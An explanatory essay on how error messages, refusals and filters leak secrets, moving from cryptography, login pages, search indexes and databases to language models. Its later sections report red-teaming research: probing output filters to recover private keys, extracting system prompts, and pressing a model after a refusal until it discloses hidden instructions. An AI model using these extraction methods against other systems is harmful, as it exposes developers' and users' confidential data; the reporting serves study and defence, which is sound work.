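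The one exception is that even a correctly made message has a tiny chance of decrypting to the wrong value, and such a failure can reveal something about the private key. For the version of ML-KEM that NIST recommends as the default, the probability is $2^{-164.8}$, or about 1 in $4 \times 10^{49}$. People on the mailing list debated whether to tell software developers about these failures at all. Quynh wanted developers to treat the probability as zero. Paul (2025) proposed warning developers not to write special code for these failures, since it might allow new attacks. Another participant objected that special handling should be impossible anyway, because a correct implementation can't distinguish these failures from ordinary corruption.

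### Does the rejection need to be hidden?

The comments that NIST (2024) summarized on its draft standard included a request to switch to explicit rejection, but NIST kept implicit rejection. The evidence that implicit rejection adds much security is weaker than one might expect after two decades of damaging error messages.

Hövelmanns and Kudinov (2025), in *Treating dishonest ciphertexts in post-quantum KEMs*, suggest that designers probably preferred implicit rejection because proofs of its security against quantum attackers came earlier. Researchers already knew that implicit rejection is at least as secure as explicit rejection. Hövelmanns and Kudinov proved that, for schemes built like ML-KEM, explicit rejection is also at least as secure as implicit rejection, apart from a rare edge case. That case can't arise if correctly made messages always decrypt correctly. Their main proof against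 quantum attackers relies on a newer mathematical model of hash functions. An alternative proof avoids this model but gives a much weaker guarantee.

They also point out that implicit rejection requires more computation and can easily turn into explicit rejection in practice. The software may take longer to reject a message, leak an internal flag or drop the connection once it notices that the key is wrong. They suggest that cautious designers make sure their scheme stays secure even if attackers can see each rejection. If their result holds up, most of ML-KEM's protection against altered messages comes from encrypting the decrypted value again and comparing the result with the message received, and hiding the outcome is a second layer of defense.

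Neither form of rejection helps if information about $m'$ leaks before the comparison is complete. When Mozilla's encryption library adopted a form of implicit rejection for RSA, the timing difference fell from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. The remaining leak came from the arithmetic that handled the decrypted number. NIST warns that following its standard doesn't guarantee a secure implementation. *CRYPTREC* (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of ML-KEM for the Japanese project of that name, therefore examines side channels in implementations as well as the scheme's mathematical security.

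## When do everyday error messages and suggestions leak?

Decrypting a message through padding errors takes skill and often thousands of queries. Getting secrets from ordinary websites and programs can take far less effort, because developers write their error messages to help the people who read them. A login page shows what went wrong, a server suggests the right spelling, a password hint helps a user remember the password, and a search box ranks documents.

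### Login and password-reset messages

When someone tries to log in, the site looks for the username among its accounts and, if it finds a match, checks the password. MITRE's *CWE-204* includes a short program that gives a different message for each failure, "unknown username" or "incorrect password". The second message confirms that the account exists. An attacker who tries names until that message appears has, in MITRE's words, "half of the necessary authentication credentials". Security specialists call this technique username enumeration.

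Giving different messages for a wrong username and a wrong password saves an attacker work in the same way as the Tenex flaw. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 usernames, only one of which has an account, and a list of 1,000 common passwords that includes the one for that account. If both failures produce the same message, the attacker may have to try all 10 million combinations. If the messages differ, the attacker can find the username in at most 10,000 tries and then the password in at most 1,000.

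Sometimes the existence of an account is the secret. On a site for people with a particular illness, an employer can enter an employee's email address and learn from a single reply whether the employee has an account.

MITRE, whose catalog of individual flaws includes the vLLM timing leak, also lists the general weaknesses behind such flaws. The broadest one that applies here, *CWE-203*, covers any difference in behavior, including timing, that lets an outsider learn about a system's internal state. CWE-204 is a narrower category within it for differences between replies. One of its examples is an operating system that had direct remote login turned off but still showed a different message when the password was correct, so an attacker could find the password without logging in.

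MITRE's *CWE-209* covers error messages that contain sensitive information, such as one from a mail server that included a password. Developers can fix these by removing the sensitive text. With username enumeration, each message is harmless by itself, but the difference between messages reveals whether a username exists, so developers have to make the messages match.

OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, recommends doing this everywhere a site checks whether an account exists:

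| Page | Reply that leaks | Recommended reply |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user ID is invalid | The user ID or password is invalid |
| Password reset | The email address isn't in the database | If the address is in the database, a reset email will follow |
| Sign-up | The user ID is already in use | An activation link is on its way to the address provided |

Fixing only the login page achieves little if another page still reveals which usernames are valid. A July 2026 advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database describes a product, MCO, whose username reminder and password reset both did this.

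A site that uses the recommended replies for password reset and sign-up can still give an honest user the real answer by email, which only the owner of the address should be able to read. A login page has no such private channel, so someone who mistypes their username can't tell whether the username or the password is wrong. OWASP acknowledges that vague messages may confuse people and even drive them away, and it lets each site decide whether to use them, depending on how critical the application is. Where a site needs to keep a specific message, OWASP suggests limiting automated attempts, for example with a CAPTCHA.

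Error messages with identical wording may still leak information, as happened with encryption errors. A server might send the same error page with a different status code, or respond faster when the account doesn't exist because it skips the password check. An older guide, OWASP's *Testing for Account Enumeration and Guessable User Account*, tells testers to compare the length of the replies as well as their text.

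People disagree about whether usernames need protecting. In *Security problem*, a user called d0rkpress complained to the developers of WordPress, the website software, that its login page showed different errors for an invalid username and a wrong password. The developers closed the report as a duplicate. The WordPress project has maintained that usernames aren't secret, in which case the message reveals nothing the site was meant to withhold.

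### Spelling suggestions in GraphQL

GraphQL is a language that apps use to request data from a server. A request names the fields to return, such as a customer's name or an order's total. The server checks these names against its schema, which lists the types of data it offers and the fields in each. Developers can request the schema itself through a feature called introspection. Companies whose servers are only for their own apps often switch introspection off so that outsiders can't browse the schema.

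When a request contains an unknown field name, many GraphQL servers search the schema for similar names and suggest one. In an example from Apollo GraphQL's *API Reference*, the documentation for a popular GraphQL server, a request for the field "help" produces an error that ends with 'Did you mean "hello"?' Such suggestions can reveal real field names even when introspection, the feature that lets clients query the schema itself, is turned off.

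Anyone can repeat this with other wrong names and collect the suggestions. GraphQL's own guide, *Security*, warns that an attacker could eventually work out the shape of an entire schema this way. The suggestions reveal only names, and a server with proper access controls will still block access to the data stored under them. But names can be sensitive too. In *Validation errors can be used to get schema details*, a GitHub discussion, the developer who raised the problem gave the example of a company's unannounced prototype features.

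Participants in that discussion disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted a separate switch for suggestions. Another feared that people would turn off introspection but forget about suggestions, leaving the leak open, and couldn't think of a reason to want one without the other. By default, Apollo's server does leave suggestions on when it turns off introspection in production mode, although Apollo GraphQL recommends hiding suggestions in production.

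In 2024 someone on the thread was still asking for news. GraphQL.js, the project's reference software for JavaScript, added the option in June 2026. In *Introducing GraphQL.js v17*, Rydzinski (2026) advises developers to use it with the rule that blocks introspection, so they still have to remember both.

Hiding the suggestions also stops only part of the leak. In another discussion on GitHub, a developer objected that a server has to reject unknown fields and accept real ones, so attackers can still find names by brute force. Without suggestions, they learn only whether each guess is right, which slows the search. But developers tend to name fields with ordinary words, like "email" or "price", so attackers can find many of them by trying a list of common words.

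GraphQL therefore describes both measures as usually not enough on their own. It recommends access controls for sensitive data and, where possible, a list of approved requests. Outsiders can't test field names on a server that runs only requests its own developers wrote in advance. A public service can't use such a list because its developers don't know in advance what customers will request.

### Password hints in the Adobe breach

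A password hint is a reminder that a user writes for themselves when choosing a password. A 2013 theft from the software company Adobe showed that hints can help reveal passwords when someone reads millions of them together, even if each hint may look harmless to the person who wrote it.

Reported sizes of the breach vary widely. According to Duo Labs' *Adobe Breach Retrospective*, Adobe first reported 2.9 million customers, while the stolen file that circulated online had 152,989,508 rows, of which 130,325,756 included an encrypted password. Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, reported that Adobe had notified more than 38 million users. That figure covered only active users, which probably explains much of the gap. Duo Labs analyzed 43,800,682 hints, about one for every three encrypted passwords.

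Adobe encrypted the passwords but not the hints. It used the same key for every password and a method called ECB, which encrypts each block of text separately. As the security writer Graham Cluley pointed out, this meant identical passwords always produced identical encrypted text. A thief who couldn't read a password could still see which users shared it and read all their hints together.

Suppose three users with the same encrypted password wrote the hints "my cat", "lasagna" and "hates Mondays". Each hint alone fits many passwords, but together they suggest "garfield". If each hint independently leaves one candidate in 100, all three leave one in a million. The webcomic xkcd drew the stolen file as a crossword, with the hints as clues and empty boxes for the passwords.

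A user who wrote a careful hint, or none, could still have their password exposed because a stranger had chosen the same one and written a more revealing hint. Some hints stated the password outright. One that Duo Labs quotes, "the password is trustno1", exposed everyone else who used that password. The encryption method also allowed partial matches, so a known password could help someone work out a longer one that contained it.

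It is less clear how many passwords the hints exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Adobe Breach is Far, Far Worse than Originally Thought* reports that the security company Sophos recovered many passwords from a sample of a million records. But Krebs on Security notes that researchers also compared the file with passwords from other large breaches, so the hints don't account for all the recovered passwords.

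Duo Labs advised sites to stop offering password hints and to confirm a user's identity through a separate channel, such as a phone call. It also recommended two-factor authentication, which its parent company sells, but the argument against hints doesn't depend on that product. People who keep random passwords in a password manager don't need hints, and for everyone else, a hint that helps the owner remember a password may also help a stranger guess it.

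Better password storage would have prevented the pooling of hints. Cluley criticized Adobe for not using a one-way hash, which no key can reverse, but a plain hash would still have given identical results for identical passwords. The usual solution is to mix a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it. The hints would still have been readable, but nobody could have used the stored passwords to tell which hints were for the same password.

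### Search results shaped by restricted documents

A company's search engine usually covers documents that some employees aren't allowed to open. Building a separate index for each person would mean processing the same documents many times, so companies often build one shared index and remove restricted documents from each person's results. The restricted documents can still affect the remaining results.

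Suggestions are the most obvious way for protected information to leak. If a search box completes phrases using every document in the index, an employee who types "merger with" might see the name of a company that appears only in the board's papers. The employee would then have seen the most sensitive words in a restricted document without opening it.

Relevance scores leak less visibly. Many search engines give more weight to rare words, since a rare word says more about what a document is about. A simple version of the weight is

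$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In an index of 1,048,576 documents, a project's code name that appears in only one document has a weight of 20. If it also appears in 15 restricted documents, the weight falls to 16. Someone who can see only the one document can't open the other 15, but its score shows that they exist.

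*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) showed that if a system searches everything and filters the results afterward, any user can get information about files they have no permission to read. The paper's alternative applied permissions during the search, so restricted files couldn't influence the results' scores.

The leak was a mostly theoretical concern until Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017) built a working attack, described in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. In controlled experiments on services including GitHub, they used relevance scores to discover words in other users' documents and to count how many documents contained a chosen word. They had to overcome several practical obstacles, such as finding out which of a service's many indexes held a given document.

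Elastic, which makes the widely used search engine Elasticsearch, warns in its documentation that people with access to only some documents may still learn which words appear in the others and how many contain a given word. When an administrator restricts access to individual documents, Elasticsearch ignores requests for spelling and completion suggestions, but it still calculates relevance scores from the whole index. Administrators who need stricter separation can give each group its own index, though this takes more storage and processing.

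### Help that draws on more than the user may see

A login page reads the list of accounts, a GraphQL server reads its schema and a search engine reads every document, all on behalf of users who aren't allowed to read that information themselves. In one of MITRE's examples for CWE-209, a program with high privileges let users choose a file for it to process. When someone chose a restricted file, the program couldn't parse the contents and quoted them in its error message.

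Search engines and spelling suggestions can avoid leaks by drawing only on what the person asking is allowed to read. A login page has to check each attempt against the stored password, so its designers can only limit what the reply reveals and how often someone may try. Adobe's password hints needed to be kept apart from one another, because each was meant to help one person and became far more revealing next to the others.

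The designers of these features were thinking of honest users, who have no reason to compare replies, so a feature can work well for years without anyone noticing the leak.

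## Can a refusal give the secret away?

A system can refuse any question that comes too close to protected information, but the refusal is safe only if the person asking can't work out what caused it.

Suppose a company's database holds the bonuses of three employees, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in thousands of dollars. Users may ask for totals and maximums, but the database refuses to give any answer that would let someone work out one person's bonus. A user asks for the largest of the three and gets 9, which is safe because any of the three employees could have received that bonus. The user then asks for the larger of $a$ and $b$.

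If either of the other two values is 9, the database can answer "9", because the user still can't tell which value is 9. If both are smaller, say 7 and 4, the answer "7" would show that $c$ is 9, so the database refuses. But it refuses only when $c$ alone is 9, so the refusal reveals $c$ as surely as the answer would have, and hides only the 7.

If each of the three employees was equally likely to have the single top bonus, the refusal reveals $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is enough to identify who has it.

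### Deciding without looking at the data

In database research, an auditor is a program that decides which questions to answer. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example in which one refusal reveals three people's numbers. A user learns that the numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The answer would reveal someone's number only if all three were 5, so when the auditor refuses, the user knows that each number is 5.

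Refusals reveal more if the auditor ignores them when judging later questions. In a second example, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would place someone's value within a range one unit wide. A user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. The user concludes that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, because only a sum of at most 1 or at least 199 would reveal that much. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor answers 50, which looks harmless by itself. But that answer rules out a second value of 99 or more, so the first two values must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

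As one remedy, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that keeps track of what refusals reveal and takes this into account before it answers the next question.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a different remedy in *Simulatable Auditing*. Their auditor decides whether to refuse a question based only on that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already knows. A user with a copy of the auditor's program could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. Similarly, the tampering check in authenticated encryption is safe because an attacker knows in advance that the receiver will reject an altered message.

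In the bonus example, this auditor would consider every answer the user might get to the second question. An answer below 9 would expose $c$, so the auditor refuses whether or not $c$ has the top bonus. The user learns nothing from the refusal but also loses a useful answer. If each employee is equally likely to have the top bonus, the true answer would be 9 two times out of three, and the auditor could have given it safely.

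An auditor may have to refuse many more questions when the data consist of yes or no values. If a user asks how many people in a group have a disease, the answer might be "all of them" or "none of them", and either would expose everyone in the group. An auditor that allowed for every possible answer would have to refuse every such question, even about a group of a thousand people, where both answers are very unlikely. Shmatikov notes that this seems to be a reason for the auditor to look at the actual values, but then its refusals can leak information again. Adding random noise to the answers is one of the alternatives on the slides.

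### Refusing or lying

A system that can't safely tell the truth could lie instead of refusing. In their 1983 paper *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied how to protect secrets when a database answers queries. The approach became known as controlled query evaluation.

*Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, by Biskup and Weibert, describes a program called a censor that checks each answer before the user sees it. The censor keeps a log of its earlier answers and a list of what the user probably knew beforehand. If the new answer, combined with this information, would let the user deduce a secret, the censor either refuses to answer or gives a different answer.

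The censor counts as secure only if, for any database in which the secret is true, there is another possible database in which it isn't true and which would have produced exactly the same answers. The user then can't be sure from the answers that the secret is true. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) applies the same idea to databases that come with a set of general rules about their subject.

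Biskup and Weibert give the example of a job applicant with a terminal illness. The database must hide the illness, but it may reveal that a healthy applicant is healthy. If the censor refused to answer only about sick applicants, a refusal would reveal that the applicant was sick. It would have to refuse for healthy applicants too, even though the true answer would do them no harm. A censor that lied could say that every applicant was healthy, but an employer who knew the policy would then learn nothing from that answer.

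Lies also have to be consistent with the censor's other answers. Suppose a patient has two illnesses, both secret, and someone asks whether the patient has at least one of them. A truthful "yes" doesn't reveal which. But if the next question is about the first illness, "yes" reveals that illness and "no" implies that the patient has the other. A censor that can only lie then has no safe reply, so it should have lied in answer to the first question. A censor that can refuse could answer the first question truthfully and refuse the next, as it would whichever illness the patient had.

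*For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) compares refusing with lying in a general model. It concludes that if users don't know what the system is protecting, refusing can keep the same secrets as lying while providing more useful answers.

The two methods can also work together. Biskup and Weibert describe a censor for databases with gaps, where the true answer to a question may be "yes", "no" or "unknown". The censor first works out which of these answers would reveal a secret. Four of the possible cases show how it then chooses a reply:

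| Answers that would reveal a secret | What the censor replies |
|---|---|
| Only "yes" | "Unknown" if the truth is "yes", otherwise the truth |
| "Yes" and "no" | Always "unknown" |
| "Yes" and "unknown" | Always "no" |
| All three | Always refuses |

The censor refuses only when all three answers are unsafe. It can determine this from the question, the log and the list of secrets without looking up the true answer, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data, as with a simulatable auditor.

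The second row fits another of their examples. Jim is supposed to be doing housework but secretly goes to watch his team play football. If his wife later asks whether the team won, he can't say yes or no. He can't refuse to tell her either, because that would suggest he knows the result and so was at the match. His only safe reply is that he doesn't know.

The test's weakness is that it checks only whether the user can be certain of the secret. Suppose a database of 1,000 applicants lists 10 as terminally ill and 980 as healthy, and has no information about the other 10. If the censor follows the first row of the table, it replies "unknown" for the 10 sick applicants and the 10 with missing records. An employer who hears "unknown" can't be sure that the applicant is ill, so the censor passes the test. But the chance that the database lists the applicant as ill has risen from 1% to 50%, which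 may be enough for the employer to hire someone else.

Sometimes a censor must also choose which facts to withhold. If two facts are harmless separately but reveal a secret together, the censor could safely release either one, and the policy doesn't specify which. To avoid an arbitrary choice, one version of the method in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* releases only what every one of the best possible censors would release. That version passes the test, but in this example the user would get neither fact.

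### Cover stories in databases

Some databases, especially military ones, hold records at several levels of secrecy and show each user only the records their clearance allows. Such a database can leak a secret when someone adds a record. Suppose a secret record shows that flight 62 is carrying missiles. A clerk without clearance sees no flight 62 and tries to create one. If the database replies that the number is already in use, the clerk learns that there is a secret flight.

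Database designers responded with polyinstantiation, which means keeping several versions of the same record for users with different clearances. The database accepts the clerk's flight 62 and stores it alongside the secret one. Officials can also write the less secret version themselves as a cover story, so the clerk sees a flight 62 carrying tents.

A cover story hides the fact that there is anything to hide, which a refusal can't do. But it puts false information into a system that people use for their work. A planner who believes the record might try to load more tents onto an aircraft that has no room for them, and staff with clearance have to know which of the two versions is true. (Whether an AI system may lie to protect a secret is a question of honesty as well as security.)

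### Neither confirm nor deny

Public bodies face the same problem when people ask what information they hold. The UK's Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to know whether a public body holds certain information and a separate right to receive it. If saying whether it holds the information would itself reveal something sensitive, the body may "neither confirm nor deny" that it does.

*When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, a guide from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, describes a man who asked the Department for Work and Pensions about surveillance he believed it had carried out on him. The department confirmed that it held some information but refused to release it. In 2021 a tribunal ruled that the department should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any information, because the confirmation itself disclosed personal information.

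A "neither confirm nor deny" reply works only if public bodies also give it when they hold nothing. The guide quotes a 2012 ruling that otherwise "there would be little point in it", since the reply would amount to an admission. An earlier ruling pointed out that if the police deny holding a file on one person and later won't deny holding one on another, the second person can conclude that they have a file. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny*, which deals with law enforcement, warns that people will notice over time if a body gives this reply only when it holds information.

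*Glomarization FAQ*, a forum post, makes the same point with a police interview. The police ask someone about urinating in public, which the person has done, and the person refuses to confirm or deny it. The police then ask about murder, bank robbery and selling drugs, and the person truthfully denies them all. The police now know the answer to the first question, because it is the only one the person refused. Short of lying, the only way to keep the secret is to refuse all the questions. (The title comes from the American name for such replies, a "Glomar response", after a ship the CIA used to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine.)

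A policy of refusing every question is hard to maintain because people with nothing to hide usually gain by saying so. If they all answer, the police will suspect anyone who refuses. The policy protects guilty people only if enough innocent people also refuse and accept some disadvantage. A public body can maintain such a policy more easily than a group of strangers because it can make the rule for all its staff.

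The ICO's examples show what the public loses when an authority refuses to confirm or deny something. The Greater London Authority refused to say whether the Mayor of London had an official car, which it said was its standard reply to such questions. The ICO accepted this because the answer could help someone planning an attack. The Cabinet Office gave the same kind of reply to a request about climate change, arguing that a plain answer would show how much importance the government gave it in planning for national security. The ICO saw a strong public interest in knowing whether the government had considered climate change as a security matter, but decided the risk outweighed it.

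Privacy International (2018), a campaign group, asked police forces for records about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to collect data from nearby phones. The forces would neither confirm nor deny holding any. The group successfully challenged that reply for legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but the regulator let the forces keep it for internal policy guidance and purchase records.

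Refusing to confirm or deny also makes less sense once the facts are public. The Information Rights and Wrongs blog post *NCND for personal data* praises a tribunal that rejected the regulator's argument that an NHS trust could neither confirm nor deny holding reviews of how it was run. The person asking had already published an article about one of the reviews in a trade journal.

### When "no comment" is a comment

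Officials need to reply consistently even after a leak to the press. When classified information appears in a newspaper or on a website, readers often can't tell whether it is accurate, and an official who corrects or confirms it shows them. The US Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) tells employees with access to classified information how to avoid doing this. Its definition of a comment includes anything that would help someone without clearance find the information or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate.

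This covers much more than speech. Employees may read and collect published documents about nuclear weapons, but they must not collect only those that contain classified information, because the selection would show which ones do. They may cite a well-known book that contains some classified information if the citation doesn't point to that part. They must not mark a passage as accurate, or tell any outsider except the person who submitted a document that the department is reviewing it. The department also warns that removing a document from a computer can draw attention to it.

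The bulletin warns that selective use of "no comment" may confirm classified information. An official who answers five questions about a weapon and says "no comment" to the sixth has shown the audience which one is sensitive. The department suggests replying to questions in a classified subject area with "We do not comment on this type of information." The refusal then depends on the topic, which the audience already knows, rather than on the answer.

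This is difficult in practice because the same bulletin allows officials to comment on a classified subject if they know the specific information is unclassified. An official who comments freely under this rule makes each remaining refusal more revealing. The department also allows exceptions when it must discuss a published document for safety or public health reasons.

The rule behind the bulletin, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), barred people with authorized access from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of classified nuclear information in public. The department has since revised that part of the code (Federal Register, 2018).

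Trying to stop a publication raises a similar problem, since an official can't object to an article without revealing that something in it matters. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. The lawsuit showed the public that officials believed the article contained secret information, but a reader who knew only that the government had sued couldn't have told which parts were accurate.

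### Filters that reveal what they protect

AI companies face this problem when they block a model's replies. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. Some systems therefore have an output filter that blocks any text matching the training data.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter can reveal what was in the data. If it blocks every passage of a certain length that appears in the data, then any passage of that length that the model writes can't have been there. A passage's absence from the output is weaker evidence that it was in the data, because the model might have written something else even without the filter. Users who can switch the filter off can compare the model's output with and without it. Other users can set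 up the conversation so that the model would almost certainly write the passage, in which case its failure to do so suggests that the filter blocked it.

The researchers tested this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that users could switch on or off. They didn't know exactly how the filter worked, but it seemed to block near matches as well as exact ones. They tested code that developers had added to a popular open-source project at different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could still write all the code they tested from after October 2021, but it failed to write much of the older code. The researchers concluded that the training data had probably been collected up to that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models. The experiment exposed no secrets because the code was public.

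A second experiment showed that a filter can leak text the model was not trained on. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, and added 1,000 private keys of the kind people use to log in to remote computers. None of the keys were in the model's training data. By testing which continuations the filter blocked, the researchers recovered about 90% of the keys, one short piece at a time. As with the Tenex password, the search was feasible only because they could check each piece separately.

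The success rate was almost the same for the smallest model as for one more than 20 times larger, which makes sense if the secret is in the filter. The attack needed an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries, depending on the model, so a strict query budget would have stopped it. The attacker also had to know the text just before the key, but such keys start with a standard header.

Filters on what users type can also leak information. Some systems try to detect attacks by looking for suspicious patterns across many users' questions, since an attacker may use several accounts. If the system rejects a question because it resembles someone else's, the rejection reveals something about what the other person asked. Without the filter, that person's questions would not have affected anyone else's replies.

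The remedy from *Simulatable Auditing* doesn't work for a filter that has to consult the training data. A designer could instead block a whole category, much as the Department of Energy recommends. For example, a filter that blocked everything in the format of a private key would reveal nothing about which keys were in the data. But it would also block the harmless sample keys that programmers use in documentation and tests. For ordinary prose or code, no such category is narrow enough to leave the model useful.

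### The names ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, reach the name and stop with an error message. People tried other names and found several more that had the same effect.

The block revealed more than an ordinary refusal would have. ChatGPT could discuss almost anyone, so a sudden error at one name showed that the name was on some kind of list. It also showed that the model had been about to write the name and that a separate filter had probably stopped it. Once users had found several blocked names, they could look for what those people had in common. Some had publicly complained that ChatGPT made up damaging claims about them, which suggested that OpenAI had blocked their names in response.

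That explanation didn't fit every name. Users speculated about which David Mayer had asked for the block and why, but OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. The users had correctly inferred that a filter existed, but they couldn't tell from the error message why the filter included the name.

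## Can a chatbot keep its instructions and secrets hidden?

A login program can compare an attempt with the stored password and reply only "wrong". A language model doesn't keep a secret separate from its replies in this way, because it calculates each word or part of a word in turn from all the text it has received. That text includes the conversation so far and the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. A secret anywhere in that text can influence every word the model writes, even when the subject is unrelated.

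A model told to keep a secret still has to process it, because it can't follow the order "don't mention the violin" without processing the word "violin". Suppose the model is about to write a story, and an office and an orchestra are equally likely settings. Even a slight influence from the secret could lead it to choose the orchestra. Holtzman and West (2026) offer this explanation for the results of an experiment in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, though they studied only what the models wrote, not their internal processing.

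### Secret words in short stories

Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. They used 15 words, including objects such as "lighthouse", abstract ideas such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice". In a new conversation, the same model then read two of the stories and had to choose which one was written with a particular secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Most models answered 420 of these questions, covering every pair of stories in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever story comes first.

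No story contained its secret word, but the guesser did clearly better than chance for five of the seven models. One story whose secret word was "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". The table shows how often the guesser chose correctly after the ordinary instruction not to hint and after a stricter one.

| Model that wrote the stories | Told not to hint | Told to avoid every association |
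|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Under the stricter order, the model had to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader could connect with the secret. For every model except DeepSeek, the guesser then picked the wrong story most of the time, because the stories had moved so far from the secret that a story with a different secret looked like a better match. For example, when the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. The guesser was right only 8.8% of the time with GPT-5.4, but a reader who knows about this tendency can reverse every choice and be right 91.2% of the time, which is more often than the guesser was right with any model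 under the milder order.

The stricter order did help against readers who had no particular word in mind. In a separate test, a model had to name the secret word without being given any options. It succeeded in 45 of 210 trials after the ordinary order and in two of 210 after the stricter one.

Avoiding a secret word can also reveal it when several replies are compared. Under the stricter order, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read several of the stories could guess the secret because the lighthouse was missing.

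Short jokes leaked nothing the guesser could use, and its accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%. The models mostly told stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, which gave the guesser few clues. Jokes with a long, elaborate setup did leak information for some models, because the models had more choices to make when writing them.

Another approach gave the model a decoy word to focus on instead of the secret. For Llama 4, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. The decoy lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus but didn't work for Sonnet. Larger models leaked more in the two families of open models that Holtzman and West compared by size. The smallest leaked little or nothing, while those with 12 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached 83% or 84%.

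### What the stories can't show

The word-naming test makes the leak look larger than it would be for an ordinary reader. The guesser had up to 20 tries and saw its previous wrong guesses each time, while someone reading a chatbot's story gets no such feedback. The guesser named "lighthouse" and "violin" on the first try but needed nine tries to reach "cactus". Feedback alone doesn't explain the successes, though, because 20 tries are very few for finding one word among thousands, and Holtzman and West report only one false positive.

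GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% is harder to interpret. Holtzman and West see it as a leak in reverse, as if the model treated the ordinary order like the stricter one. But the 420 questions were about only 15 stories, so one unusual story could affect many answers. The guesser was right every time about "entropy" and wrong every time about "bracket". Without the questions about "bracket" and "copper", the score would have been about 48%, close to chance. When Opus and DeepSeek read GPT-5.4's stories, they scored 43% and 50%.

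GPT-5.4 may therefore have leaked very little under the ordinary order. That wouldn't make it safe in general, because the guesser could often identify the word under the stricter order, and was right 99% of the time when GPT-5.4 had no order to hide it.

A real secret such as a randomly generated password also lacks the associations that a story can pick up from a word like "violin". Even ordinary nouns chosen at random leaked less than the original list, with accuracy between 60% and 70% for the four models that had scored highest. The main test also gave the guesser the word and only two stories to choose from. An answer that is right 79% of the time gives about 0.26 bits of information, far too little to identify an unknown secret by itself. Holtzman and West didn't formally test human readers.

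Secrets with a clear theme and few possible values are probably most at risk. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of money. If it then uses phrases like "running out of money" when writing about an unrelated topic, a reader may suspect the truth. The reader only needs to work out whether the company is short of money, not the exact words of the instruction.

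### From Bing's "Sydney" to systematic tests

Models can also state hidden text outright, and most research on this is about system prompts. A system prompt may give the chatbot a name and a tone, list subjects it should refuse to discuss and describe the tools it can use. It may also contain documents for answering questions, and some tutoring programs put the solution to the student's exercise there. Commercial services' prompts can be long. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected some that were longer than 4,000 tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

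In an early case from 2023, the prompt for Microsoft's Bing Chat appeared online, including the chatbot's code name, "Sydney", and rules for its behavior. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a full disclosure of the prompt. But outsiders can rarely compare such a text with the original, and models are good at inventing plausible instructions.

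Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, avoided this problem by using prompts they already knew. They gave prompts from three collections to 11 models and tried to recover each one with a fixed list of at most 105 queries. They counted a prompt as recovered if at least 90% of its tokens appeared in the result in the right order. They recovered between 68% and 95% of the prompts, depending on the model. For GPT-4, they recovered 86%, for less than a dollar per prompt.

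Some of these models received markers separating the developer's text from the user's, but the markers didn't prevent the leaks. A limit on the number of queries would have had to be very strict to help, because the queries worked without adapting to the replies.

### When the user objects

A refusal may not last once the user pushes back. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, tested ten models as assistants that answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine. Each system prompt held instructions and two documents. The first message combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text, and it drew out the instructions, the documents or both 17.7% of the time. A second message complained that the model had disobeyed and repeated the request. The success rate then rose to 86.2%, and for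 GPT-4 it rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

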